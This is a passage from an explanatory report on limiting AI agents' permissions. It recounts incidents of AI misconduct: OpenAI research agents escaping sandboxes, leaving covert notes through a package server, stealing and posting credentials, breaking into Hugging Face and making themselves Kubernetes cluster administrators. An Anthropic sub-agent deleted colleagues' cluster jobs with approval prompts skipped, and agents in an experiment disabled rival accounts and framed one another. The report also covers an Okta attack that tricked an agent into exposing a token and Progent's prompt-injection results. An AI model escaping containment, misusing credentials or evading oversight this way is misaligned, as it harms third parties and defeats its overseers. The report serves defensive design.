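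Giving each run its own credential would not have solved this either. Agents could still read each other's notes in a shared directory, although the logs would then show who wrote them. To stop the notes, a laboratory would have to give each run a separate package store and discard it afterwards, or install the packages before the agent starts. Even a shared store that agents can only read may let them pass a little information to each other, because agents at OpenAI could see which packages others had fetched. An agent could, in principle, send one bit by choosing whether to fetch a particular package.

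OpenAI's outbound network controls kept working for a time after a sandbox failed. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine, a simulated computer, in which its sandbox ran. It tried to reach the internet from there, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package server, which provided a way around both the sandbox and the network controls.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI's own cluster

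On 10 July, four days after OpenAI stopped handing out a shared credential, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they allowed writing and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could also use them.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials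 it had found among the agents' files and learned that the company had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

OpenAI had begun looking because of events inside its own network. On 19 July agents broke out of a container belonging to the package server and took control of the machine it ran on. From there they became administrators of a cluster that ran on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. A cluster administrator can start, change or stop almost anything on the cluster. In a Black Hat security conference talk quoted in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI staff named "over-permissioning of specific service accounts" as one of the weaknesses the agents used.

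The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to internal machines and may have opened part of the research network to the internet. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and does not mention any access to model weights. For a laboratory, this episode is arguably more serious than that attack, because the agents gained control of systems meant to contain and observe them.

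A separate run the same day showed that an agent's access can outlast the agent. Agents built on a different model found the server's signing key, with code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had stolen the key on 13 July and left it there. The later agents used it to make themselves administrators.

### What tighter permissions would have stopped

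| What agents did | Tighter permission | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Left one another notes | No storage that two runs share | Prevents it |
| Reached the internet through the package server | Server may connect only to package registries | Blocks most destinations, even if the flaw works |
| Became administrators of the server | A separate credential for each run | Little, though logs would identify the run |
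| Reused a stolen signing key | No reading without a login; a fresh store for each run | Prevents the reuse but not the theft |
| Took control of a cluster | Service accounts limited to their own jobs | Fewer systems within reach after the first machine falls |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats the case as a failure of least privilege and says the entire escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure "with broader access than it needed". That fits the notes in May, which agents could not have exchanged without an unnecessary permission, but it fits the later events less well. On 26 June a fault in the server's software turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's, and it would probably have done the same to a credential belonging to one run.

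Giving agents read-only access would not have been enough either. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the same product. A user with read-only access to one kind of package store could make the server send requests to unintended addresses and return the replies. Whatever part that flaw played at OpenAI, the server's permissions matter as much as the agent's. A firewall that limits the server to a few registries makes such a flaw less useful, even before anyone knows it exists.

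On 26 May, some agents that had permission to use the internet through OpenAI's web cache set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a web search through it. A laboratory that approves a site where users can run their own programs in effect also gives its agents access to whatever those programs can reach.

Least privilege limits the damage an unknown flaw can cause, but it does not guarantee that agents will not find one. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The July evidence is consistent with this view, but the system involved had several avoidable security gaps, so the evidence cannot show how a stricter system would have performed.

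### OpenAI's remedies

On 20 July, responders disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, whereas containers share the host's kernel. OpenAI then removed the package server from the research sandboxes.

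OpenAI's longer-term plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The security part restricts research clusters to approved destinations and sets stricter rules for high-risk workloads. It should also stop workloads from changing their own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July when they created the load balancers.

- These workloads get no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a cached service where a task needs it.
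- Two separate layers enforce their network limits, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster.
- High-risk or untrusted code from models has to run inside virtual machines, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that this code can reach.

The case for two layers is stronger when many agents run at once. Suppose that one agent has a probability *p* of getting through a barrier, and that *n* agents try independently. The probability that at least one succeeds is

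1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past a barrier, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If each must get past two unrelated barriers with those same odds, its chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that any agent succeeds falls to about 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, and copies of one model do not make independent attempts. If the copies can also share what they learn, one success may be enough for all of them. The calculation also fails if both barriers depend on the same software or the same administrator's credential, which is why OpenAI's plan calls for layers that work independently.

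The plan covers networks in much more detail than logins. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. Neither source states whether each run now has its own credential for shared services. Removing the package server fixes the known case, but any later service with a shared login would recreate the problem.

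OpenAI has also changed how staff should respond to the most severe alerts. They should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default, but only if someone classes the alert as severe.

OpenAI is using its own models to test the new boundaries in the rebuilt sandboxes. This should find some mistakes, but OpenAI has published no results that would let outsiders judge how well these measures work.

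### What research lost

OpenAI warned in July that its emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed workloads one at a time before letting them resume.

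By 18 August some workloads had resumed, but a significant number of training and evaluation workloads for Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

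OpenAI has not separated the disruption caused by losing the package server from the disruption caused by its other changes. The loss probably affects some work more than others. A researcher who knows which packages an evaluation needs can install them before it starts, which takes some preparation. An agent on an open-ended task may discover only halfway through that it needs another library, and then has to find a different method or wait for a person to supply the library.

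## Separate identities and task-limited credentials: OpenAI's persistent agents

A person deciding whether to give an agent an extra library should know which agent is asking and why, but a shared login cannot show either. In November 2026, OpenAI published a design for agents that run continuously inside the company. The design includes an identity for the agent.

OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* (2026) uses OpenClaw as its example, an open-source agent that runs on a computer and accepts instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack. OpenClaw can reach its user's files, email and calendar. As Mint's *OpenClaw* pointed out in February, an attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access.

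It is harder to decide when permissions should end if an agent runs continuously. A credential for the learning-rate task can expire with the task, but an agent that runs for months has many tasks and no natural end. If it keeps every permission it once needed, it slowly acquires something like an employee's standing access. *CreepScope* (2026) notes that a system can authorise every action correctly and still fail to keep an agent's privileges minimal over its lifetime.

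### The parts of OpenAI's design

The design combines trusted control services, a sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability (mostly logs). OpenAI already had versions of most of these for Codex, its coding agent, and explains how they work in its Codex documents.

- **Control services.** Engineers call the part of a system that decides what the other parts may do its control plane. If it runs outside the sandbox, an agent that takes over the sandbox still cannot change its own permissions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a simple form of this, in which administrators set requirements for Codex that employees cannot override.
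- **Sandbox.** By default, Codex can write only inside the project directory and has no network access. It can read much more widely, because compilers and other tools depend on files elsewhere on the machine.
- **Automatic review.** When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, keep the roles apart because an agent whose job is to finish the task has a reason to treat the boundary as an obstacle.
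- **Identity.** In May, OpenAI required Codex to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, and kept its login tokens in the operating system's password store. That suits an assistant that an employee starts and watches. A persistent agent also works when nobody is at the keyboard, so it makes sense to give it an account and permissions of its own.
- **Logs.** Codex can record the user's prompts, approval decisions, the results of tools, and network requests that the system allowed or blocked. When security software flags something odd, another agent reads these logs to work out what the user had asked for, and passes its analysis to the security team.

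The wide read access can expose credentials. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that configuration files containing API keys may remain readable. The lack of a network connection stops a command from sending a key out directly, but many tasks need a connection.

An agent's caution does little to protect a secret. Researchers at Okta, which sells identity software, gave an OpenClaw agent full access to a computer, including the owner's stored passwords, according to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*. They then played an attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account. They persuaded the agent that the owner understood the risks and had it display a login token in a terminal window. After resetting the agent so that it had no memory of displaying the token, they told it to take a screenshot of the desktop, which put the token within the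 attacker's reach. Persuasion could not have exposed the token if the agent had been unable to read it.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. OpenAI's toolkit for outside developers also keeps credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). In the learning-rate task, a broker could work as follows.

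1. The agent asks for an action in a fixed format, such as "submit job: checkpoint 380, learning rate 0.0003, eight GPUs, six hours". It sends no password.
2. The broker identifies the caller. The platform gave the sandbox an identity when it started it, so the agent cannot simply claim another agent's name.
3. The broker looks up the agent's current task and the policy for that task. If no rule permits the request, it refuses.
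4. If a rule does permit it, the broker makes the call itself, using a secret that the agent cannot read, and returns the result. Alternatively, it issues a token that works only for this action and only for a short time.
5. The broker records the request, the decision and the result under the agent's name, with the name of the person who assigned the task. The agent cannot write to this log.

Having the broker make the call is safer because the agent never holds a token that could be stolen. This works well for small requests such as submitting a job, but large transfers usually need a token because all the data, such as a 2-terabyte checkpoint, would otherwise have to pass through the broker.

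*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for cloud systems, uses tokens that last 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest time Amazon's service supports. At 10 megabytes a second, 900 seconds is enough to copy 9 gigabytes. A short lifetime is therefore not enough, and the design also restricts each token to particular operations and resources. A six-hour training job will outlast either token, but the token only needs to cover submitting the job. The scheduler can then run the job under its own identity, with permission to read one checkpoint and write to one directory.

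Many tokens work for whoever presents them. If one agent posts such a token on a message board, as an agent at OpenAI did with Hugging Face credentials in July, every other agent that reads the board can use it. A laboratory can instead tie a token to a private key, so that the caller has to sign each request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) checked a system of this kind against eight cases, including a token stolen without its key, a reused signature, and a genuine token presented for a forbidden action. The system handled all eight correctly. But an agent that can read the private key can post it along with the token, so the key has to stay outside the sandbox.

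A broker concentrates risk because it can use every credential it holds and every agent can send it requests, which puts it in nearly the same position as OpenAI's package server. The broker should therefore accept only a few kinds of request, run no code that an agent supplies, and connect only to the services it needs. A flaw could still expose all of its credentials, so a laboratory might reasonably run separate brokers for training, storage and outside services.

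### The learning-rate task as a policy

The broker's policy for this task could be quite short:

```
allow read_file   when path in [training script, settings, results/lr-test/*]
allow submit_job  when script == sha256:9f2c... and checkpoint == 380
                  and learning_rate in [0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001]
                  and gpus <= 8 and hours <= 6
                  and output is inside results/lr-test/
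allow run_grader  when model is inside results/lr-test/
allow write_file  when path == results/lr-test/report.md
refuse everything else
total: 3 jobs, 144 GPU-hours; all permissions end after 24 hours
```

Here the agent passes the learning rate as a setting to an unmodified script, and the broker checks the script's hash. Because the agent cannot change the script, it cannot turn the job into a confused deputy, but it also cannot repair a bug without new permission.

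Much of the restriction comes from the conditions on particular values. OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another, uses permissions called scopes, which usually name only a kind of operation. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains with a payment example, a scope can permit transfers but cannot specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. A scope for submitting jobs would likewise let the agent choose any checkpoint and any number of GPUs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found a similar gap in common toolkits for building agents, which let a developer choose an agent's tools but do not by default authorise each call.

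OpenAI offers finer control to business customers who build "workspace agents" in ChatGPT. The builder can restrict the values that each agent sends to an app, and actions that write data need human approval by default.

Rules about the text of a command are weaker than limits on the credential it uses. OpenAI's published sample settings for Codex let it run three commands for inspecting a Kubernetes cluster without approval, including "get". That command also retrieves stored secrets if the credential has permission to read them, so such a rule is safe only if the credential is narrow too.

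Either the broker or the scheduler has to keep a running count to enforce the total in the last line of the policy. Checking each request separately, which is enough for the rules above it, would allow 100 permitted jobs to use 4,800 GPU-hours.

### Setting permissions before the task is known

The learning-rate request specifies almost everything the agent will need, but many research requests don't. If the researcher instead asks why the error in a training run jumped overnight, the cause might be the data, the code, the settings or a faulty processor, and the agent learns where to look only as it investigates. A policy that covers every possibility is close to standing access, but one that covers too little leaves the agent unable to finish. In May, agents at OpenAI that lacked a file or a connection tried other ways to get it.

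| Approach | Who sets the permissions | For the overnight jump in error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | Administrators, once for all agents of a kind | Read all of the project's logs, data and code | Most tasks need only a fraction |
| Requests during the task | The agent asks; a person or separate system decides | Start with the logs, then ask for the data | Interruptions and careless approvals |
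| Policy for each task | A model, from the text of the request | Read the logs and settings of that run | The model may misjudge the task |

Fixed roles are easy to inspect and don't require a model to interpret anything. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says organisations settled for them because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. But a role can only be as narrow as the organisation's habits allow. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI's leadership had received warnings about internal security, including overly broad access to documents, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. Much of the company's code was in a shared repository, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects have separate,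 restricted systems and that the repository contains no model weights. An agent with an ordinary engineer's role could presumably have read the same material, and much faster.

Requesting permissions during the task suits open-ended work better. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). This works only if agents request no more than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario experiment in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than needed in over 30% of cases.

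The protection that approval requests provide also depends on the people who answer them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". A Python command can run almost any program, so these users had given up most of the protection to avoid interruptions.

A policy for each task avoids many of those interruptions. An agent's task arrives as text, so a model can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. The text may be vague, though, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader policy than the user intended. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), reduces this risk by predicting the permissions before any repository text or tool output is available. The predicted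 permissions are the upper limit for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit. A hostile file in the repository therefore cannot raise the limit, but the agent also cannot exceed it after discovering a legitimate need for more access, which would be a serious drawback when investigating the overnight jump.

Even when the task is fully known, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. An agent could compare the three learning rates by reading the results directory or by asking a grading service for the scores, and neither permission includes the other. MiniScope, another research system, uses the fact that some scopes contain others, then assigns weights to choose among the remaining options. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the lowest-weight choice is unique. In practice,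 the calculation depends on someone's judgement of which permission is more dangerous.

### What Progent's experiments measured

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines a policy for each task with requests for more permissions during the task. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request, as rules much like those in the learning-rate example. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change, without seeing the result of the call. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

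The proposal goes to a solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would permit and the old one would not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Lowering the limit in the learning-rate policy from eight GPUs to four passes this check. Raising it to 16 fails because the solver can find a 12-GPU job that the old limit would have blocked, so the change has to go to an approver.

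The team tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, a simpler defence that removed whole tools but placed no conditions on their arguments let more attacks through than Progent did and prevented more legitimate work.

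Those figures come from a setting in which the approver accepted every widening of the policy, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case to represent a careless user. Because every widening was accepted, the solver's check blocked nothing in the main tests, so the low attack rates mostly show that the model wrote good policies. The initial policy, with no later changes, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious reviewer examined the initial policy and every widening, no attacks succeeded.

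The system seems to need little human attention, since only 6% of policy changes required approval. The paper doesn't report delay, which could matter because a single tool call can lead to two more model calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring delay and wrongful refusals as well as the attacks a system prevents.

These results may apply only partly to machine-learning research. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. More importantly, a tool for sending money has a few named arguments, and a suspicious recipient is visible in one of them, whereas a research agent writes and runs code. The command "python train.py" looks the same whether the script trains a model or copies a checkpoint somewhere else. CapScope's setting is closer, since its agents read, write and edit files and run shell commands, but the text of a shell command may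 also reveal little about what the program will do. For research agents, it seems better to enforce the policy at the storage system and the scheduler, which receive the request for an actual file or job.

### When the model writes a bad policy

A policy written by a model can contain that model's mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people also find these hard to write by hand. It adds that hostile text in a tool's output might lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy.

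Progent uses the solver to defend against hostile text. An attacker may deceive the model into proposing a wider policy, but the proposal has no effect until someone approves it. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on the update step, including planted text that told the model to permit the attacker's tools. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones, even when every widening was approved.

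Progent has less protection against a bad initial policy. The solver compares each policy with the one before it, so it has nothing to compare the initial policy with. If the model starts by allowing jobs of any size, later policies can keep that permission without triggering an alarm. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest, but they concede that an ambiguous request can produce excessive permissions. For sensitive work, they offer human review of the initial policy.

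That assumption is riskier in an AI laboratory. In Anthropic's internal phishing test, the malicious instructions were in the user's own prompt, so a policy based on that prompt might have permitted the theft. One agent may also write another's task, and the policy writer may be a copy of the agent that the policy is meant to limit.

Progent lets an organisation set general rules that no task policy can override. A laboratory could use these to forbid access to credential files and cap the size of any job, leaving the model to choose permissions only within those limits. This seems the most sensible division of work, because the model then does less damage if it misjudges what a task needs. The limits would still not catch an agent that misuses permissions it needs. The Progent paper excludes two attacks that steer an agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another, since booking a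 hotel is within the task. An agent that deliberately runs a poor experiment poses the same difficulty.

### How US banks restrict their agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened the same kinds of control since the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The banks are restricting which credentials and systems agents can use, and adding agents to their existing identity-management programmes. They are also keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of its actions. Some of these controls existed before the attack, and the report gives no figures on how well they work.

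Banks use agents for jobs such as loan processing and fraud detection, which probably need mostly the same systems each day. Fixed roles should therefore suit banks better than research laboratories. Banks are also limiting how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do, which would help with any persistent agent.

Stopping an agent can interrupt a bank's business, so banks are testing backup processes along with their "kill switches". They are also studying how to detect an agent that has started using a human employee's credentials. Giving the agent a separate identity does not help detect this, because its actions appear in the logs under the employee's name.

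## Agents that inherit an employee's access: deleted cluster jobs at Anthropic

Many employees start agents from their own accounts, so an agent can act under an employee's name without stealing credentials. This is probably how a sub-agent at Anthropic (an agent started by another agent to do part of its work) deleted a large number of jobs from one of the company's clusters. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its second Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026.

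### The deletion and the missing record

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the employee had given the main agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started its sub-agents with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions" because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. In Claude Code, this setting turns off all prompts asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it unsafe in most situations, but people who tire of clicking "approve" use it anyway.

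Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI. Its offline monitoring, in which a model reads records of agents' work afterwards, did not cover the employee or the sub-agents. As thezvi points out, the company found the agents and shut them down only because jobs had disappeared. Sub-agents that broke nothing might have kept running unnoticed.

Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The scheduler's records might show which jobs were deleted, but not why. A log of the sub-agent's commands could help distinguish a careless search that matched too many jobs from a decision to delete colleagues' jobs that were in its way. Neither commentary on the report gives the date, the number of jobs, their owners or the amount of work lost.

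The sub-agent's intention affects how Anthropic classifies the incident, because the company's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic lists the incident among failures of its safety processes. thezvi cites an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who argues that a model can do harm, and even bring about a misaligned system, just by starting sub-agents carelessly. The objection seems right for permissions, since the jobs are gone whatever the sub-agent intended.

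Monitoring would probably have helped more to explain the deletion than to prevent it. Where Anthropic does monitor common coding agents, two models review their activity after the event. One reads 25% of the agents' consequential tool calls, together with the prompts that led to them. The other reads all the output that these agents produce with extended reasoning, but not the prompts.

Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from bypassing the prompts. The commentaries do not name these controls, but elsewhere the Risk Report lists four kinds of blocking measure: weight security, sandboxing in training and evaluations, reviews of code changes, and sandboxing with blocking classifiers for internal use. The last seems the best fit, because it can stop a command before it runs. Offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or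 all use of very sensitive clusters, though Anthropic says it is working on this.

### How a sub-agent gets the employee's access

Neither commentary states which identity the agents used. Usually, a sub-agent inherits the employee's access without anyone deciding to grant it.

1. The employee logs in. The credential for the scheduler sits in a file that the employee's programs can read.
2. The employee starts the agent. The operating system runs it under the employee's user account, so the agent can read the same file.
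3. The agent starts a sub-agent with an ordinary command. The new program gets the same user account and a copy of the same settings.
4. The sub-agent asks the scheduler to delete some jobs and presents the employee's credential. The scheduler finds the credential valid and looks up what the employee may delete.

At the last step, the scheduler has no way to tell the sub-agent's request from one that the employee typed.

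A sub-agent has the employee's power to delete jobs whether or not approval prompts are on, but turning them off removes the chance for someone to object. A rule for delegation must therefore ensure that a sub-agent has no more permissions and no fewer checks than the agent that started it. CapScope, the research system that sets an upper limit on permissions before a coding task begins, addresses the permissions part of this rule.

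Many schedulers let ordinary users delete only their own jobs. When agents share an employee's account, those jobs include everything the employee or any of the agents submitted. If the deleted jobs at Anthropic all belonged to the employee's account, this rule would have allowed the deletion. If they belonged to colleagues, the account had wider rights than an ordinary user's.

Anthropic had long intended to narrow its employees' access. Its record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to set permissions by role and limit researchers' privileges "to only what is essential". Carrying out that plan in full might not have prevented the incident, because researchers who run experiments need to be able to delete jobs, and an agent working under a researcher's account can delete them too.

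### Four limits in the scheduler

A laboratory could narrow this access by giving each agent an identity of its own and having the scheduler enforce four limits.

The first is a separate project space for each agent, an area of the cluster with its own jobs and settings (a "namespace" in Kubernetes). The agent can submit and manage jobs there but cannot control jobs elsewhere.

Within that space, each agent may delete only the jobs that it or its sub-agents created, so the main agent can clean up after a sub-agent that has finished or crashed. The scheduler itself has to record who created each job, because an agent that can edit an ownership label can claim any job. Kubernetes' standard role system can confine deletion to one namespace but can't limit it to jobs the caller created, so a laboratory would have to add that check.

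A compute quota limits what the agent can start. If *q*(*a*) is the quota of agent *a*, *u*(*a*) is what its own jobs have used, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are its sub-agents, the scheduler enforces

*u*(*a*) + *q*(*c*₁) + … + *q*(*c*ₙ) ≤ *q*(*a*).

In the learning-rate task, the main agent had 144 GPU-hours. It could give 40 to each of three sub-agents and keep 24. If each sub-agent inherited the full quota instead, the four agents together could use 576. The quota should also limit the priority of an agent's jobs. Some schedulers stop low-priority jobs to make room for high-priority ones, so an agent with no priority limit could halt a colleague's run without deleting anything.

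The last limit makes delegation work in one direction only. When an agent starts a sub-agent, it requests a set of permissions *R*, and the scheduler grants

*P*(sub-agent) = *P*(agent) ∩ *R*,

which means only those requested permissions that the agent itself holds. However long the chain grows, no sub-agent can have a permission that the first agent lacked. But the rule does nothing about a first agent that starts with too much. If that agent holds all of the employee's permissions and requests the same set for each sub-agent, every sub-agent gets the lot, as in the usual arrangement. The employee's permissions therefore have to shrink when the first agent starts.

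### Where the deletion request fails

Suppose that a sub-agent wants to remove 12 crashed jobs, all with names that begin with "eval". It asks the scheduler to delete every job whose name begins that way. The request matches 340 jobs: its own 12, another 28 that belong to a second sub-agent in the same project space, and 300 in other people's spaces. (Nobody has published the command that the sub-agent at Anthropic used.)

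If the sub-agent uses the credential of an employee who may delete jobs across the cluster, all 340 disappear. With the four limits in place, the scheduler checks the request in this order:

1. **Identity.** The credential belongs to this sub-agent and has not expired. The request passes.
2. **Delegation.** The main agent was allowed to delete jobs and passed that permission on. The request passes.
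3. **Project space.** The request includes 300 jobs in spaces where the sub-agent has no permissions. It fails here.
4. **Creator.** If the sub-agent tries again within its own space, the request matches 40 jobs, 28 of which it did not create. It fails here.

A third request that lists the 12 crashed jobs by number would pass every check. The quota doesn't apply, because deleting jobs uses no computing time.

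In the Anthropic case, the request would have failed at the third check if the jobs belonged to colleagues with separate spaces, or at the fourth if they belonged to other sub-agents on the same task. Both checks work without anyone knowing whether the sub-agent made a mistake, which is useful when nobody has a record of its reasoning.

The scheduler could instead delete the 12 permitted jobs and ignore the other 328. That would achieve the intended result but hide the error, and the sub-agent might later use the same pattern on files that have no such protection. Refusing the whole request seems better because it alerts the agent to the overly broad pattern and leaves an entry that a person can investigate.

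These checks cover only requests that go through the scheduler under the sub-agent's own identity. A sub-agent that can still read the employee's credential file can get around them, and one that can write to shared storage could ruin a colleague's job by deleting the data the job reads.

### Separating agents from one another

Agents that share a working directory can stop each other's work without contacting the scheduler. Many programs write their process number, which identifies a running program, to a file so that a script can stop them later. If two agents start the same program from one directory, the second process number may overwrite the first. When the first agent then runs the script to stop its own program, it stops the second agent's instead. The operating system allows this because both programs run under the same user account. Separate directories would prevent this accident,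 and separate user accounts would also prevent an agent from stopping another's process by specifying its number directly.

Agents may also interfere with one another on purpose. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers had three Claude agents work on the same software project with incompatible instructions, without telling them about one another. When changes interfered with their tasks, the agents assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled rival accounts, revoked permissions and cut off access to shared computing resources. They also wrote some scripts to frame other agents.

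The researchers set up the conflict, so the experiment does not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. Still, agents that different employees start on the same cluster may well have no information about each other, and their tasks may compete for the same processors. Least privilege would not resolve such a conflict, but an agent without permission to manage accounts cannot disable another agent's account.

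Agents can still work together when they are kept separate. In another experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects and to review one another's findings. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could write to a shared forum. With this setup, an agent can read another agent's findings but cannot stop that agent's programs. The forum still needs monitoring, because agents at OpenAI used their message board to pass on working credentials.

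### Work that an agent could no longer do alone

The limits on deletion would cause little difficulty in a well-defined experiment, where an agent mostly needs to manage its own jobs. They would hinder shared maintenance and the debugging of problems that involve several people's work.

| Task | What the agent could not do alone | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Clear out jobs that colleagues have abandoned | Delete them | The scheduler removes finished jobs after a set time; the agent sends owners a list of the rest |
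| Free processors held by a colleague's frozen job | Stop the job | The owner or an on-call engineer confirms |
| Take a faulty machine out of use | Stop the jobs running on it | A narrow permission to block new jobs there while current ones finish |
| Find out which job is overloading shared storage | Pause other people's jobs one by one | Read each job's usage figures |
| Investigate a colleague's crashed run | Restart or change the original | Read its logs and rerun it in the agent's own space |

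Most of the substitutes need broad read access to job information, which has its own risks because logs can contain credentials and details of confidential projects. On a cluster with very sensitive resources, a laboratory might reasonably restrict read access too, but an agent could then do much less of the debugging.

The GPU time wasted while waiting for a person depends heavily on how quickly someone answers. Suppose a frozen job holds 64 GPUs. If its owner is asleep and nobody can act for eight hours, the job wastes 512 GPU-hours. If an on-call engineer answers in 15 minutes, it wastes 16. For comparison, suppose the 328 jobs wrongly included in the deletion request each use eight GPUs and save a checkpoint every hour. Deleting them would lose an average of half an hour of work per job, or 1,312 GPU-hours, not counting the time to restart them.

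With these illustrative figures, one mass deletion wastes about as much computing time as two and a half nights of waiting. A laboratory that considered only computing time, and had nobody on call, might therefore let agents stop frozen jobs and accept an occasional mass deletion. The argument for the limits is stronger where jobs save their progress rarely, where an engineer can respond quickly, or where an agent with the same access could do worse than waste computing time. The last condition probably applied to the cluster in Anthropic's incident, given how sensitive its resources were.

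Narrower permissions can also let a laboratory use agents in more places. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with read-only access to a database, which may be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to a live system. Similarly, a laboratory could let many agents diagnose problems across the whole cluster but allow only a few to stop other people's jobs.

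## Approving agents' actions one by one: Claude Code

A limit in the scheduler or the storage system applies the same way to every request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also checks individual actions just before they run. The sub-agent that deleted the cluster jobs was running with that check turned off. Since launch, Anthropic has twice changed what triggers the check and who performs it.

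| Version | What runs freely | What triggers a check | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | Reading files; a few harmless commands | Changing a file, running a command, using the network | The user |
| Sandbox (October 2025) | Commands that stay within set directories and approved network addresses | Reaching anything outside those limits | The user |
| Auto mode (March 2026) | Reading files; editing files in the project | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents | A classifier |

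### A prompt before each risky action

Originally, Claude Code could read files but had to ask the user before changing one, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions exceptions for a few safe commands, such as "echo", which prints text. The user read the proposed command and approved or refused it. This system relied on users being developers who could read shell commands and knew which ones delete files.

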